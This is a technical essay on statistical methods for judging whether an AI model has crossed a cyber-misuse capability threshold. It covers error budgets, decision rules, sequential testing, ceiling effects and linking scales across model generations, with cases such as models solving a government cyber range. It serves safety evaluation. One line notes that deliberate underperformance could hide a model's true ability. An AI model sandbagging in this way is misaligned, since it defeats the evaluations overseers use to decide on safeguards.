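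Checking the cut score against outcomes is the hardest part. A nursing board can in principle follow the nurses it has licensed, but attackers publish little, mostly about their successes, and many victims don't report attacks. Murray and colleagues found that data were especially scarce on failed attacks and on the success of individual steps. Criminals' methods also change within a year or two. Safeguards make checking harder still, because if a developer restricts every model above the cut score and no serious attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the models may never have been dangerous enough to need them.

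A confirmed case of misuse can show that a cut score is too high. Jackson and colleagues recount Anthropic's report of a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and extort money from them. A cut score for enabling such attacks should be no higher than that agent's ability. The absence of known cases is much weaker evidence that a cut score is too low, because attackers may not have tried, or nobody may have noticed.

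## Deciding whether a model has crossed the cut score

A cut score applies to a model's true ability, but a developer has only an estimate of it. Suppose the cut score is 1.5 and a new model's estimated ability is 1.2, with a standard error of 0.4. The estimate is below the cut score, but the true ability could easily be above it. The developer needs to work out how likely that is and how bad it would be to misclassify the model in either direction.

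### Sources of error

The standard error should cover everything that could have come out differently, whereas the usual formula covers only luck on individual attempts. This is an invented error budget for a test with 25 tasks and four runs of each, where every task has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty close to the system's ability:

| Source | What could have come out differently | Standard error |
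|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | The same system might solve a task that it failed | 0.20 |
| Choice of tasks | Other tasks of equal difficulty might suit the system better or worse | 0.20 |
| Calibration | The task difficulties are estimates | 0.15 |
| Scoring | Graders may accept failures or reject successes | 0.10 |
| Cut-score panel | Another panel might choose a different cut score | 0.22 |
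| Total | | 0.40 |

When errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. An analyst who treated the 100 runs as independent results and ignored every other source of error would report a standard error of 0.20, half the true figure.

The total error should include the panel's error because the decision depends on the gap between the model's ability and the cut score. But a developer that has already lowered its cut score to allow for disagreement in the panel should leave this error out, or it will count the same uncertainty twice.

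Run-to-run variation can be large. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that, on four tasks, 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configurations. When Bulut predicted coding runs from other runs with the same model and scaffold, the 95% intervals contained the actual ability only 58% of the time.

Scoring mistakes can also be much larger than those in the table. Bulut found two public result files that contradicted the submitters' reports. One marked every task as unsolved, although the submitter had reported a score of 69.6%. Including the two files would have increased the estimated variance of the model–scaffold pair effect more than fivefold.

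Reliability statistics may not reveal scoring errors. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short answers against checklists. A common reliability coefficient was 0.52 for both the model's verdicts and error-free verdicts, even though the model's error rate was 4.7%. To measure scoring errors, a developer needs people to check a sample of the results by hand.

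### Why ten runs on six tasks are not sixty results

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced in 1963, splits the variation in scores by source. An analyst can then calculate how much the error would shrink with more tasks, more runs or more graders. With n tasks and r runs of each, the variance of a system's average score is:

error variance = σ²(tasks) / n + σ²(runs) / (n × r)

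Suppose a system has an average success rate of 50% on some kind of task, but its chance of success varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The variance between tasks is 0.09, and luck on individual runs adds 0.16. Six tasks with ten runs each give a standard error of 13 points, while 60 different tasks with one run each would give 6.5. The 60 runs on six tasks give about the same precision as 14 single attempts at different tasks. Even unlimited runs on the six tasks would leave an error of 12 points, because more runs don't reduce the error from sampling only six tasks.

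The choice of tasks would not matter if the developer only wanted to know how well the system does on those six. NIST's *New Report* (2026) calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A capability threshold refers to attacks in general, so it requires generalized accuracy or an ability estimate that generalizes in the same way.

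It is easy to make the mistake of reporting an interval that ignores the choice of tasks. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, one system attempted 26 tasks three times each. The 95% interval for its average score was 0.305 to 0.326 with the tasks held fixed, and wider when the researchers also allowed for the choice of tasks.

On an ability scale, calibration accounts for differences in difficulty, so the variation between tasks is smaller than in raw percentages. The remaining variation arises because a particular system does better or worse on some tasks than their difficulty implies. The error budget above assumes that this variation has a standard deviation of 1 logit, which gives an error of 0.20 logits over 25 tasks.

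Generalizability theory also separates errors that change the ranking of systems from errors that shift every score. A shared shift leaves the ranking intact but can move a system across the cut score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as graders, recommends the dependability coefficient for decisions that involve a cut score, because it counts shared shifts as error and the coefficient for rankings does not.

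*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks and estimated reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, for nine of them. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, had reliabilities from 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised these by at most 0.10, because the benchmarks covered too few scaffolds. The scores themselves were less reliable than the rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliabilities close to zero on several. Hardy and colleagues concluded that these data could not support decisions based on absolute scores.

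That conclusion applies less strongly to a calibrated cyber scale, because their analysis counts a set of tasks that happens to be hard as a source of error, while calibration corrects for difficulty. Specifying the scaffold in the threshold also removes the error from the choice of scaffold, but the result then applies only to the model with that scaffold. None of the nine benchmarks tests cyber ability. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat a stable leaderboard as evidence that a model is below a fixed threshold.

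A small pilot can show where extra testing would help most. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models grade 141 answers for safety. The graders' disagreement about particular answers accounted for 44% of the variance, while the wording of the grading prompt accounted for only 4%. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignored this disagreement, covered the true value 80% of the time. The same problem could affect cyber tasks in which a language model grades written reports.

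### The decision rule

A false alarm means adding safeguards to a model that is below the cut score. A miss means leaving them off a model that is above it. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the chance that the model's ability exceeds the cut score. Adding the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving them off has an expected cost of pM. Adding them is therefore cheaper when:

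p > F / (F + M)

In the example, the estimate of 1.2 is 0.75 standard errors below the cut score of 1.5. Under a normal distribution, the chance that the true ability is above the cut score is 23%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should treat the model as having crossed the threshold whenever that chance exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. It should do so here, even though the estimate is below the cut score.

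The chance that the model has crossed the cut score reaches 10% when its estimate is 1.28 standard errors below the cut score, which is 1.5 − 1.28 × 0.4, or about 1.0. This is the action point, the lowest estimate at which the developer adds safeguards. The naive standard error of 0.20 is too small. It would have put the chance at 7%, and the developer would have left the safeguards off.

The same rule appears in other fields. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives it for allocating donor kidneys. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses it to decide whether to approve a production process, and notes that guard bands, which are safety margins on the acceptable side of a limit, approximate the rule. In the cyber example, the guard band is the half logit between the action point and the cut score.

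The decision depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, so the developer doesn't need to measure how bad each one is separately. It can also report the ratio at which the decision would change. If the model has a 23% chance of having crossed the cut score, the safeguards are worth adding when a miss is more than 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is five times as bad and someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad would therefore both add safeguards to this model.

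The ratio between the losses from a miss and those from a false alarm is still hard to estimate. A false alarm uses computing power, causes delay and leads safeguards to obstruct legitimate security work, and a developer can measure most of these losses. The losses from a miss depend on how much harm attackers would do before the developer noticed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that misuse thresholds should be based on expected harm, but says that important quantitative uncertainties remain for cyber. The developer's own losses come mostly from false alarms, while other people bear most of the harm from a miss, so an outside body should have a say in the ratio.

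The rule treats all misses as equally harmful, although a model at 3.0 would presumably do more damage than one at 1.6. A developer with an estimate of how harm rises with ability could instead average the harm over the plausible abilities. The 23% chance also holds only if the developer had no view of the model's ability before testing. If experience with similar models had suggested an ability of about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, the chance would fall to 14%, which is still above 10%. A developer could choose a prior that makes its model look safe, so it should set the prior before testing.

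### How often the decision would be wrong

Classification accuracy is the chance that a test puts a system on the correct side of the cut score. Classification consistency is the chance that two separate tests put it on the same side. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, treat consistency as a form of reliability and accuracy as closer to validity.

Both depend on the system's true ability. With a cut score of 1.5, a standard error of 0.4 and an action point of about 1.0, they are:

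| True ability | Chance of safeguards | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 89% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 2.0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

A rule that catches 90% of systems exactly at the cut score also applies the safeguards about half the time to a system with a true ability of 1.0, which does not need them. The developer can use the table to decide whether to accept these unnecessary safeguards or build a more precise test.

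An overall reliability coefficient is the variance of true abilities divided by the variance of estimated abilities, so it depends on which systems are in the pool and doesn't measure how likely the test is to misclassify a given model. With a standard error of 0.4 logits, reliability is 0.96 if abilities in the pool have a standard deviation of 2 logits and 0.61 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but the test is equally likely to misclassify a given model in both cases. A developer could raise the coefficient by adding very weak models to the pool, without making the decision about its newest model any more accurate.

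Average accuracy across many systems can mislead too. Lee and Harris describe a population in which 95% of people have mastered a skill. Classifying everyone as a master would be 95% accurate but wrong for every non-master. If five of 100 models are above a cyber threshold, a test that classifies every model as below it is also 95% accurate, but it misses all five. A developer should therefore report accuracy separately for abilities just below and just above the cut score.

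High consistency does not guarantee accuracy, because two tests that share a faulty calibration may give the same wrong result every time. A proper check on consistency requires new tasks and a separate calibration.

### Building the test around the cut score

A test for a threshold decision needs to be precise near the cut score, and its precision elsewhere matters much less. Suppose the developer wants to reduce the part of the standard error that comes from individual runs to 0.25 at the cut score. The test then needs 16 units of information, by the information formula. A task whose difficulty equals the cut score provides 0.25 units if its discrimination is 1 and 1 unit if its discrimination is 2, so the test needs 64 tasks of the first kind or 16 of the second.

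Steeper tasks need difficulties closer to the cut score. If every difficulty were one logit away from it, the test would need 81 tasks with a discrimination of 1, 17 more than if every difficulty were at the cut score. With a discrimination of 2, it would need about 38, more than twice as many as at the cut score. A short test with steep tasks therefore relies heavily on accurate calibration, and difficulties estimated from human times may not be accurate enough for the hard tasks near a threshold.

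An unlucky choice of tasks also affects a short test more. If systems again do better or worse on particular tasks with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the standard error rises from 0.25 to 0.28 with 64 tasks and from 0.25 to 0.35 with 16.

Kaur (2026) makes a similar point about red-teaming in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on a test where dangerous models give harmful answers 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%. The success rate against safe models matters too, because a procedure that succeeds equally often against both kinds provides no evidence. But a cyber task with a discrimination of 2 can have success rates of 90% and 10% for two systems only if their abilities are about 2.2 logits apart, so deciding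 whether a system close to the cut score has crossed it takes many tasks.

More precise testing also benefits the developer. If the total standard error fell from 0.4 to 0.25, the action point would rise from about 1.0 to 1.2, and fewer safe models would get unnecessary safeguards. The opposite rule, which adds safeguards only when a model is clearly above the cut score, would reward a developer for imprecise testing.

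### Adaptive and sequential tests

An adaptive test chooses each task based on the results so far, usually the one whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. Bulut tested this method by replaying results from SWE-bench Verified. Ability estimates from ten adaptive tasks correlated at 0.94 with estimates from all 500, compared with 0.88 for ten random tasks. With 25 adaptive tasks, the correlation was 0.98. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptive questions were enough to recover the full score on several safety benchmarks.

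These correlations are less reassuring for a threshold decision. The abilities in Bulut's data have a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits, so a correlation of 0.98 still leaves a typical error of about 0.35 logits. An error of that size is very good for placing a system on a leaderboard, but it is nearly as large as the error in the running example. Choosing tasks near the cut score is also more efficient for a threshold decision than choosing them near the system's estimated ability, because the developer doesn't need to know exactly how weak a weak system is.

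A sequential test stops as soon as the results are clear enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. The developer picks one ability clearly below the cut score and one clearly above it, say 1.0 and 2.0. After each task, it calculates how much more probable the results are at the higher ability than at the lower one. It stops when this ratio passes an upper or lower limit:

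upper limit = (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate

lower limit = miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the developer accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm at an ability of 1.0 and a 1% chance of a miss at 2.0. The limits on the ratio are then 9.9 and 0.011. If each task has a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 1, a success multiplies the ratio by 1.65 and a failure divides it by 1.65. The developer therefore declares the threshold crossed when successes outnumber failures by five, and not crossed when failures outnumber successes by nine.

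| True ability | Average number of tasks | Chance of declaring the threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12 | under 1% |
| 1.0 | 32 | 8% |
| 1.5 | 45 | 64% |
| 2.0 | 20 | 99% |
| 3.5 | 7 | over 99% |

A fixed-length test with about the same error rates would need between 55 and 60 tasks. The sequential test saves many tasks for models well above or below the cut score and far fewer for those near it. An individual test can also run much longer than average, so the developer needs to set a maximum length and a rule for classifying models that are still undecided when they reach it. The cautious rule is to treat them as having crossed the cut score.

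Stopping early saves the most when each run is expensive. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of their nine-benchmark collection at more than $47,000. A cyber range that takes a system many hours is also worth skipping if it is already clear whether the model has crossed the cut score. UK AISI's 50-million-token runs cost only $10 on average. At that price, most of the expense is in building and calibrating the tasks, and the developer needs the whole bank however few tasks it uses. Stopping early also keeps the unused tasks secret for later models, but it can take longer because the developer can't run every task at once. Running tasks in batches of five or ten is a reasonable compromise.

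A more serious drawback of short tests for AI is that seven results are too few to check the calculation's assumptions that the tasks are independent and their difficulties correct. They are also too few to show whether a system is failing tasks it should solve. A sequential test is a sensible way to confirm that a model is far above a cut score. But before concluding that a model is below one, a developer should give it enough tasks to check the pattern of results.

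### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

Developers already act before they have proof. OpenAI applied its Critical precautions to Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This is the cautious side of the decision rule without a number attached. The number makes a considerable difference, as these readings show for a cut score of 1.5 and a standard error of 0.4:

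| Rule | Action point | Implied cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless the chance is below 1% | 0.57 | 99 times |
| Act unless the chance is below 5% | 0.84 | 19 times |
| Act unless the chance is below 10% | 0.99 | 9 times |
| Act if crossing is more likely than not | 1.50 | equal |
| Act only if the chance is above 95% | 2.16 | one nineteenth |

Each of the first three rows is a plausible reading of "cannot rule out". A model with an estimate of 0.7 would get safeguards under the first reading but not under the other two. If a developer doesn't state a figure, it could apply different readings to different models, perhaps without noticing.

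A numerical threshold also lets developers calculate how much testing they need to rule out a given rate of success or harmful behaviour. Kaur calculates that if a model behaves harmfully in 1% of trials, it takes 299 trials to bring the chance of seeing no harmful behaviour below 5%. By the same calculation, ruling out a 10% success rate on some kind of attack takes 29 independent attempts, all of them failures. If a model fails all five of its attempts at a cyber range, the developer can't rule out even a 40% success rate at that standard.

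A developer can build a track record by reporting probabilities. If it reports about a 10% chance that each of 20 models is above the cut score, later and better tests should show that about two of them were. If those tests show that eight were, the developer's standard errors are too small or its tests do not draw out what the models can do.

The argument against a stated error rate is that it covers only the errors someone thought to include. The 23% does not account for a poor scaffold, deliberate underperformance or a missing type of attack, any of which could make a model look weaker than it is. "Cannot rule out" is vague, but it allows for such doubts. A developer that uses the calculated probability can still allow for them by treating it as a minimum standard. Its leadership could then add safeguards even when the probability is below the limit, and would have to add them when it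 is above.

### What to publish

For an outsider to check the decision, a developer should publish:

- **The rule:** the cut score and its standard error, the cost ratio, any prior and the maximum test length, all with a date before testing began.
- **The system:** the exact model version and every test condition that the threshold specifies.
- **Every configuration it tried:** otherwise it could report only the one with the lowest score.
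- **The results:** one row per run, with a code for the task, its type, difficulty, discrimination and source of calibration, and whether the system succeeded, failed, refused or ran out of tokens.
- **The error budget:** a standard error for each source, and the number of results that people checked by hand.
- **The conclusion:** the ability estimate, its standard error, the chance of exceeding the cut score, and the cost ratio at which the decision would change.
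- **The test's performance:** accuracy and consistency at several abilities near the cut score, preferably from simulations that include all the listed errors.
- **Departures:** any runs the developer excluded, any change to the rule, and the reasons for overriding it.

None of this requires publishing the tasks, which would spoil them for later models and might help attackers. An outsider could recalculate the 23% from the coded results but could not tell whether the tasks resemble real attacks or the grading is correct. To allow those checks, the developer has to let an independent evaluator see the tasks and transcripts, rerun a sample, and publish its own estimate.

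## Keeping the threshold usable when scores jump between model generations

A developer can locate a model on the ability scale only if the model fails some of the tasks. Twice in 2026, new models solved almost all of the hardest tasks in a UK AISI test.

### Two tests that new models exhausted

UK AISI estimates time horizons from a suite of self-contained tasks, the longest of which takes a human expert about 12 hours. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon at 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In May it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six tasks rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt, under a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and solved the sixth once the institute removed the cap. Both models were well above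 the trend, but the institute could hardly measure how far above, because the suite had almost no tasks long enough for them to fail.

Six successes barely constrain the horizon estimate, because systems with very different horizons could all achieve them. Suppose all six tasks take ten hours and each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.75. A system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours (one working week) would solve all six at the first attempt 30% of the time. The chance rises to 75% for a horizon of 160 hours and 94% for 640 hours (about four working months).

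The second test was a cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges, and its designers did not deliberately leave a weak route open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT‑5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT‑6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT‑6 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT‑6 Astra's twelfth run. The institute had spent five months on the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

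*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's caveats. An error in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The range ran automatic protection software but had no security staff and no human or AI incident response. One group of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in a simulated environment. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users.

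The range had no defenders, so we can infer less from the result about a company that monitors its network. The set-up error also affects the number of successful runs. If the models would have got through the outer systems only half the time, they would have solved the intended range in at most about half of their runs.

Even on the range as it stood, 12 successes in 12 runs show only that GPT‑6.2 Astra's success rate is above about 78%, with one-sided 95% confidence. A system with a true rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. That bound applies to this network only. If UK AISI had drawn the network at random from a large set of comparable ones, beating it would show, with the same confidence, only that the model can beat at least 5% of the set. Beating 12 different networks drawn this way, once each, would have raised that bound to 78%.

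UK AISI believes the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Irregular had tested GPT‑6 Astra on other targets and found no successful attacks against fully hardened ones. Both findings can be true because "hardened" covers a wide range of difficulty.

### Jumps in ability and jumps in the score

A score can leap while ability rises steadily. Suppose a test has ten tasks, each with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 2.5, and each generation of a developer's models is 1.6 logits more able than the last:

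| Generation | Ability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.4 | under 1% |
| Second | 1.2 | 12% |
| Third | 2.8 | 88% |
| Fourth | 4.4 | over 99% |

Someone who saw only the scores would think the third generation was a breakthrough and that progress then stopped. With a discrimination of 1, the same step from the second to the third generation would raise the score from 31% to 69%. Spreading out the difficulties would make the rise even more gradual.

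Cyber ranges exaggerate gains for a different reason when evaluators count only complete runs. In a chain of 32 steps, an older system that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes 3% of its runs, while a newer one that succeeds 98% of the time finishes 52%. The gain is 1.7 logits on each step but 3.4 logits on the whole chain. If a failed step ends the run, the average number of completed steps rises from 8.7 to 23.3. That is still a large improvement, but it also shows that the older system already completed more than a quarter of the chain on average.

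The Zero Energy result probably combines a real gain with this kind of exaggeration. Irregular's ten long scenarios showed a gain of about 1.36 logits from GPT‑5.6 Sol to GPT‑6 Astra. On a single task with a discrimination of 1, the largest increase in success rate that a gain of this size can produce is from 34% to 66%. Going from no successes to 11 out of 11 requires either a much larger gain on this kind of network or a test on which success rises very steeply with ability, as it does in a long chain of stages. Knowing how many stages Sol completed before failing would help distinguish these explanations.

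On the short tasks, by contrast, Irregular's average success rates showed modest-looking rises, from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Astra could not have shown larger rises because 100% is the maximum score.

Scores can also jump when the test conditions change, even if the models stay the same. The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap scaffold then closed the gap. Anyone who had used the first ranking to clear the other 17 models as safe would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

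Extra spending can have a similar effect on records of real vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations around the time Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models with the same funding might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a code library that people and AI tools had already searched thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

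To measure a jump in ability, evaluators should run the old and new models with the same scaffold and budget, on tasks that neither model always solves or always fails. They should also report completed steps alongside completed runs.

### Ability estimates at the ceiling

IRT corrects for steep tasks, on which scores rise sharply over a narrow range of ability. In the ten-task example, it would convert scores of 12% and 88% back into abilities of 1.2 and 2.8, a gain of 1.6 logits. It can't do this once a system solves every task, because the maximum-likelihood estimate of the system's ability is then infinite. Testers call this loss of information a ceiling effect.

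A Bayesian estimate stays finite, but only because the prior holds it down. Take the earlier test of five tasks with difficulties from −2 to 2, and suppose a system solves them all. These are its most probable abilities under normal priors centred on zero:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 |

With a cut score of 1.5 and the same test results, the first prior puts the system just below the threshold and the other two put it well above. An analyst who based the prior on existing models might well choose the narrow one, which is the worst choice for a model far more capable than those. Centring the prior on the predecessor's ability plus the usual gain would be better, but the estimate would then mostly reflect the developer's own forecast.

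A perfect score can still settle a threshold decision if it comes from enough tasks. A system exactly at the cut score has a 37% chance of solving all five tasks in a set of difficulty 0, but only a 2% chance if the set has 20 tasks. After a model solves 20 out of 20, a developer can therefore conclude that it is above the cut score, although not by how much. This inference fails when the tasks are far too easy. If all 20 had a difficulty of −1.5, a system at the cut score would have a 38% chance of solving them all. Tasks that work well for deciding whether a model is High may therefore be useless for deciding whether it is Critical.

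On some tests, the highest possible score is below 100%. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the type of exploit the test requires, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum. If the same limit applies to OpenAI's run, Astra's score of 42.4% is 65% of the highest possible score. Ignoring the limit would underestimate this result by about 0.9 logits. The error would be much larger near the limit, because a model that succeeded on every exploitable flaw would still appear to fail a third of the time.

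### Harder tasks in reserve

The most direct remedy is to keep a reserve of tasks that current models cannot solve. OpenAI's set of recent flaws served this purpose. According to noze, OpenAI built it because the original ExploitBench no longer distinguished between strong models.

A reserve may not last long. Zero Energy took five months to build and lasted for one round of testing. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, extending UK AISI's suite from 12-hour to 96-hour tasks would provide about 14 months of room. Timing a 96-hour task properly would take an expert more than two working weeks, and UK AISI already has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

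Evaluators cannot confirm the difficulty of a reserve task until a model solves it. Until then, they place it on the scale mainly by how long it takes people, which is an uncertain guide to its difficulty for AI. They could discover that the whole reserve is easy for the next model just when they need it.

Tighter limits on time or tokens can restore some information without new tasks. On Zero Energy, Zorz reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT‑6.2 Astra, and Constantin gives 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT‑6 Astra. If evaluators counted only runs that finished within 15.4 hours, the newer model would succeed about half the time and the older one less often. UK AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens works the same way, and without it the institute could not calculate horizons for its best models. These limits help evaluators compare models, but a threshold concerns what an attacker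 could do, and having to spend another $261 would deter few attackers.

The institute is also adding active defences to its ranges. This should make the ranges harder and, unlike a token cap, more like real targets.

### Anchor tasks and linked scales

New tasks are useful for a fixed cut score only if analysts can place them on the old scale. If a developer calibrated a new test on its latest models and set those models' average ability to zero, a cut score of 1.5 would mean a higher ability than it did on the old scale.

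Anchor tasks are tasks that testers keep in successive versions of a test so that they can join the scales. Each anchor has a difficulty on both scales, and analysts use these pairs to find the conversion:

old-scale value = A × new-scale value + B

In the mean-sigma method, A is the standard deviation of the anchors' old difficulties divided by that of their new ones. B is their average old difficulty minus A times their average new difficulty. The Rasch model fixes A at 1, so only the shift B needs to be estimated.

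| Anchor | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| Second | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Third | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | 1.5 | −0.3 |

Here B is 1.8, so a model with an ability of 0.1 on the new scale has an ability of 1.9 on the old one, which is above the cut score of 1.5.

The link depends on each anchor being equally difficult for old and new models of the same ability. Suppose the solution to the third anchor has leaked, which makes it 1.5 logits easier for the new models and lowers its new difficulty to −0.8. B rises to 2.3, and every new model appears half a logit more able than it is. If the new models instead refuse an anchor that older models attempted, the anchor looks harder, B falls, and a dangerous model could end up below the cut score. With ten anchors, a 1.5-logit change in one of them would cause an error of only 0.15 logits.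 Analysts can also plot the old difficulties against the new ones and drop any anchor that lies far from the line, which is hard to do with only three anchors.

Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, simulated how well anchors work under poor conditions. They varied the length of the test from 20 to 80 tasks, the share of anchors from 5% to 25%, and the number of test-takers from 25 to 1,000. Which of five methods they used to calculate the conversion made little difference. Longer tests and more anchors both helped, and each could partly make up for a shortage of the other. Anchors with high discrimination also helped considerably, as did tasks that test-takers can't solve by guessing.

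Guessing is rarely an issue with cyber tasks, but having too few test-takers is a much bigger problem. The simulations did not recover the true values adequately with fewer than 100 test-takers, and a developer may have 30 AI models. Those simulations used the two- and three-parameter models. The Rasch model might need fewer test-takers because it estimates only one number per task, but this study provides no evidence that 30 would be enough.

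AI developers can run their old models on new tasks, which links the scales through the systems as well as the tasks. Examiners usually can't do the same with people. Weber and colleagues explain that people who take a test twice benefit from practice, and that few will sit through a long pool of questions. A language model starts each run with no memory of the last. Developers would need to keep the old models available and include new tasks that those models sometimes solve. The complete runs on Zero Energy provide no such overlap between Sol and the Astra models, though partial progress might.

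Linking errors build up over time. If each anchor's difficulty has a standard error of 0.5 on both scales, ten anchors determine the shift to within about 0.22 logits. After four successive links with different anchors, the error is about 0.45, more than the entire error budget in the earlier example. Keeping the same anchors throughout would avoid most of this build-up but would give solutions more time to leak. Weber and colleagues note that chains of changing anchors are less vulnerable to leaks. A developer could use a changing set for most of the test and keep a few secret tasks as a permanent check.

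### Indices that combine many benchmarks

An index can remain informative after some of its benchmarks reach their ceilings, because harder benchmarks still distinguish between models. The June 2026 version of Epoch AI's cyber index combined about fifteen benchmarks. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

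The index helped resolve a dispute about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them were nearly saturated, so the two scored about the same. Newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed a clear gap. Some of the early comparisons had also used an older checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI's index has serious weaknesses as a basis for setting a cut score. Some of its benchmarks allow one attempt per task, while others count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. Epoch AI also had to read some scores off published graphs and leave out Mythos Preview's success on UK AISI's industrial range because the institute had not given an average. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in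 source code, a skill central to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

The intervals are also wide. In the earlier calibration example, each doubling of task length added 0.75 logits of difficulty, so one doubling every 4.7 months corresponds to ability growth of about 0.16 logits a month. By that rough conversion, a model 3 to 13 months ahead of trend is 0.5 to 2.1 logits ahead. A developer can use an index this uncertain to spot an unusual model, but still needs calibrated tasks to decide whether the model has crossed the cut score.

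### Testing checkpoints during development

A jump between two released models may consist of several smaller steps during training. Testing intermediate checkpoints lets a developer see some of those steps before the final model exists. In August, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced, based on such tests, that it could not rule out Critical for the model.

UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show why one early test isn't enough. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first checkpoint solved the 32-step corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10. That difference alone could easily be luck, because two equally able versions with nine successes between them would split those successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. But the later checkpoint also solved the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts,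 which no model had done before. Epoch AI's index also places the version Anthropic gave to its partners well above the early one.

Frequent testing brings more false alarms. If each test has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, four independent tests have a 34% chance of flagging it at least once. A developer can make false alarms less disruptive by responding to each alarm with a second, longer test instead of full safeguards. Missed gains are harder to deal with. An early checkpoint may not yet be trained to use tools or work through long tasks, so it can look weak and then improve rapidly in the last stage of training, so the final version always needs its own test.

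According to Constantin, UK AISI finished testing GPT‑6.2 Astra on 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. If an outside test first revealed that a model was Critical that close to launch, the developer would have very little time to prepare safeguards.

### A warning level

A warning level is a point below the cut score at which a developer begins closer testing. It should be low enough that the next model can't jump from below the warning level to above the cut score unnoticed:

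warning level = cut score − largest expected jump − error margin

Suppose the cut score is 1.5, the largest past jump between tests was 1.0, and the error margin is 0.5, about the same as the cost-based margin in the decision rule. The warning level is then 0.0. A model with an estimate below 0.0 probably has a true ability below 0.5. If so, a successor that gains no more than 1.0 will stay below the cut score.

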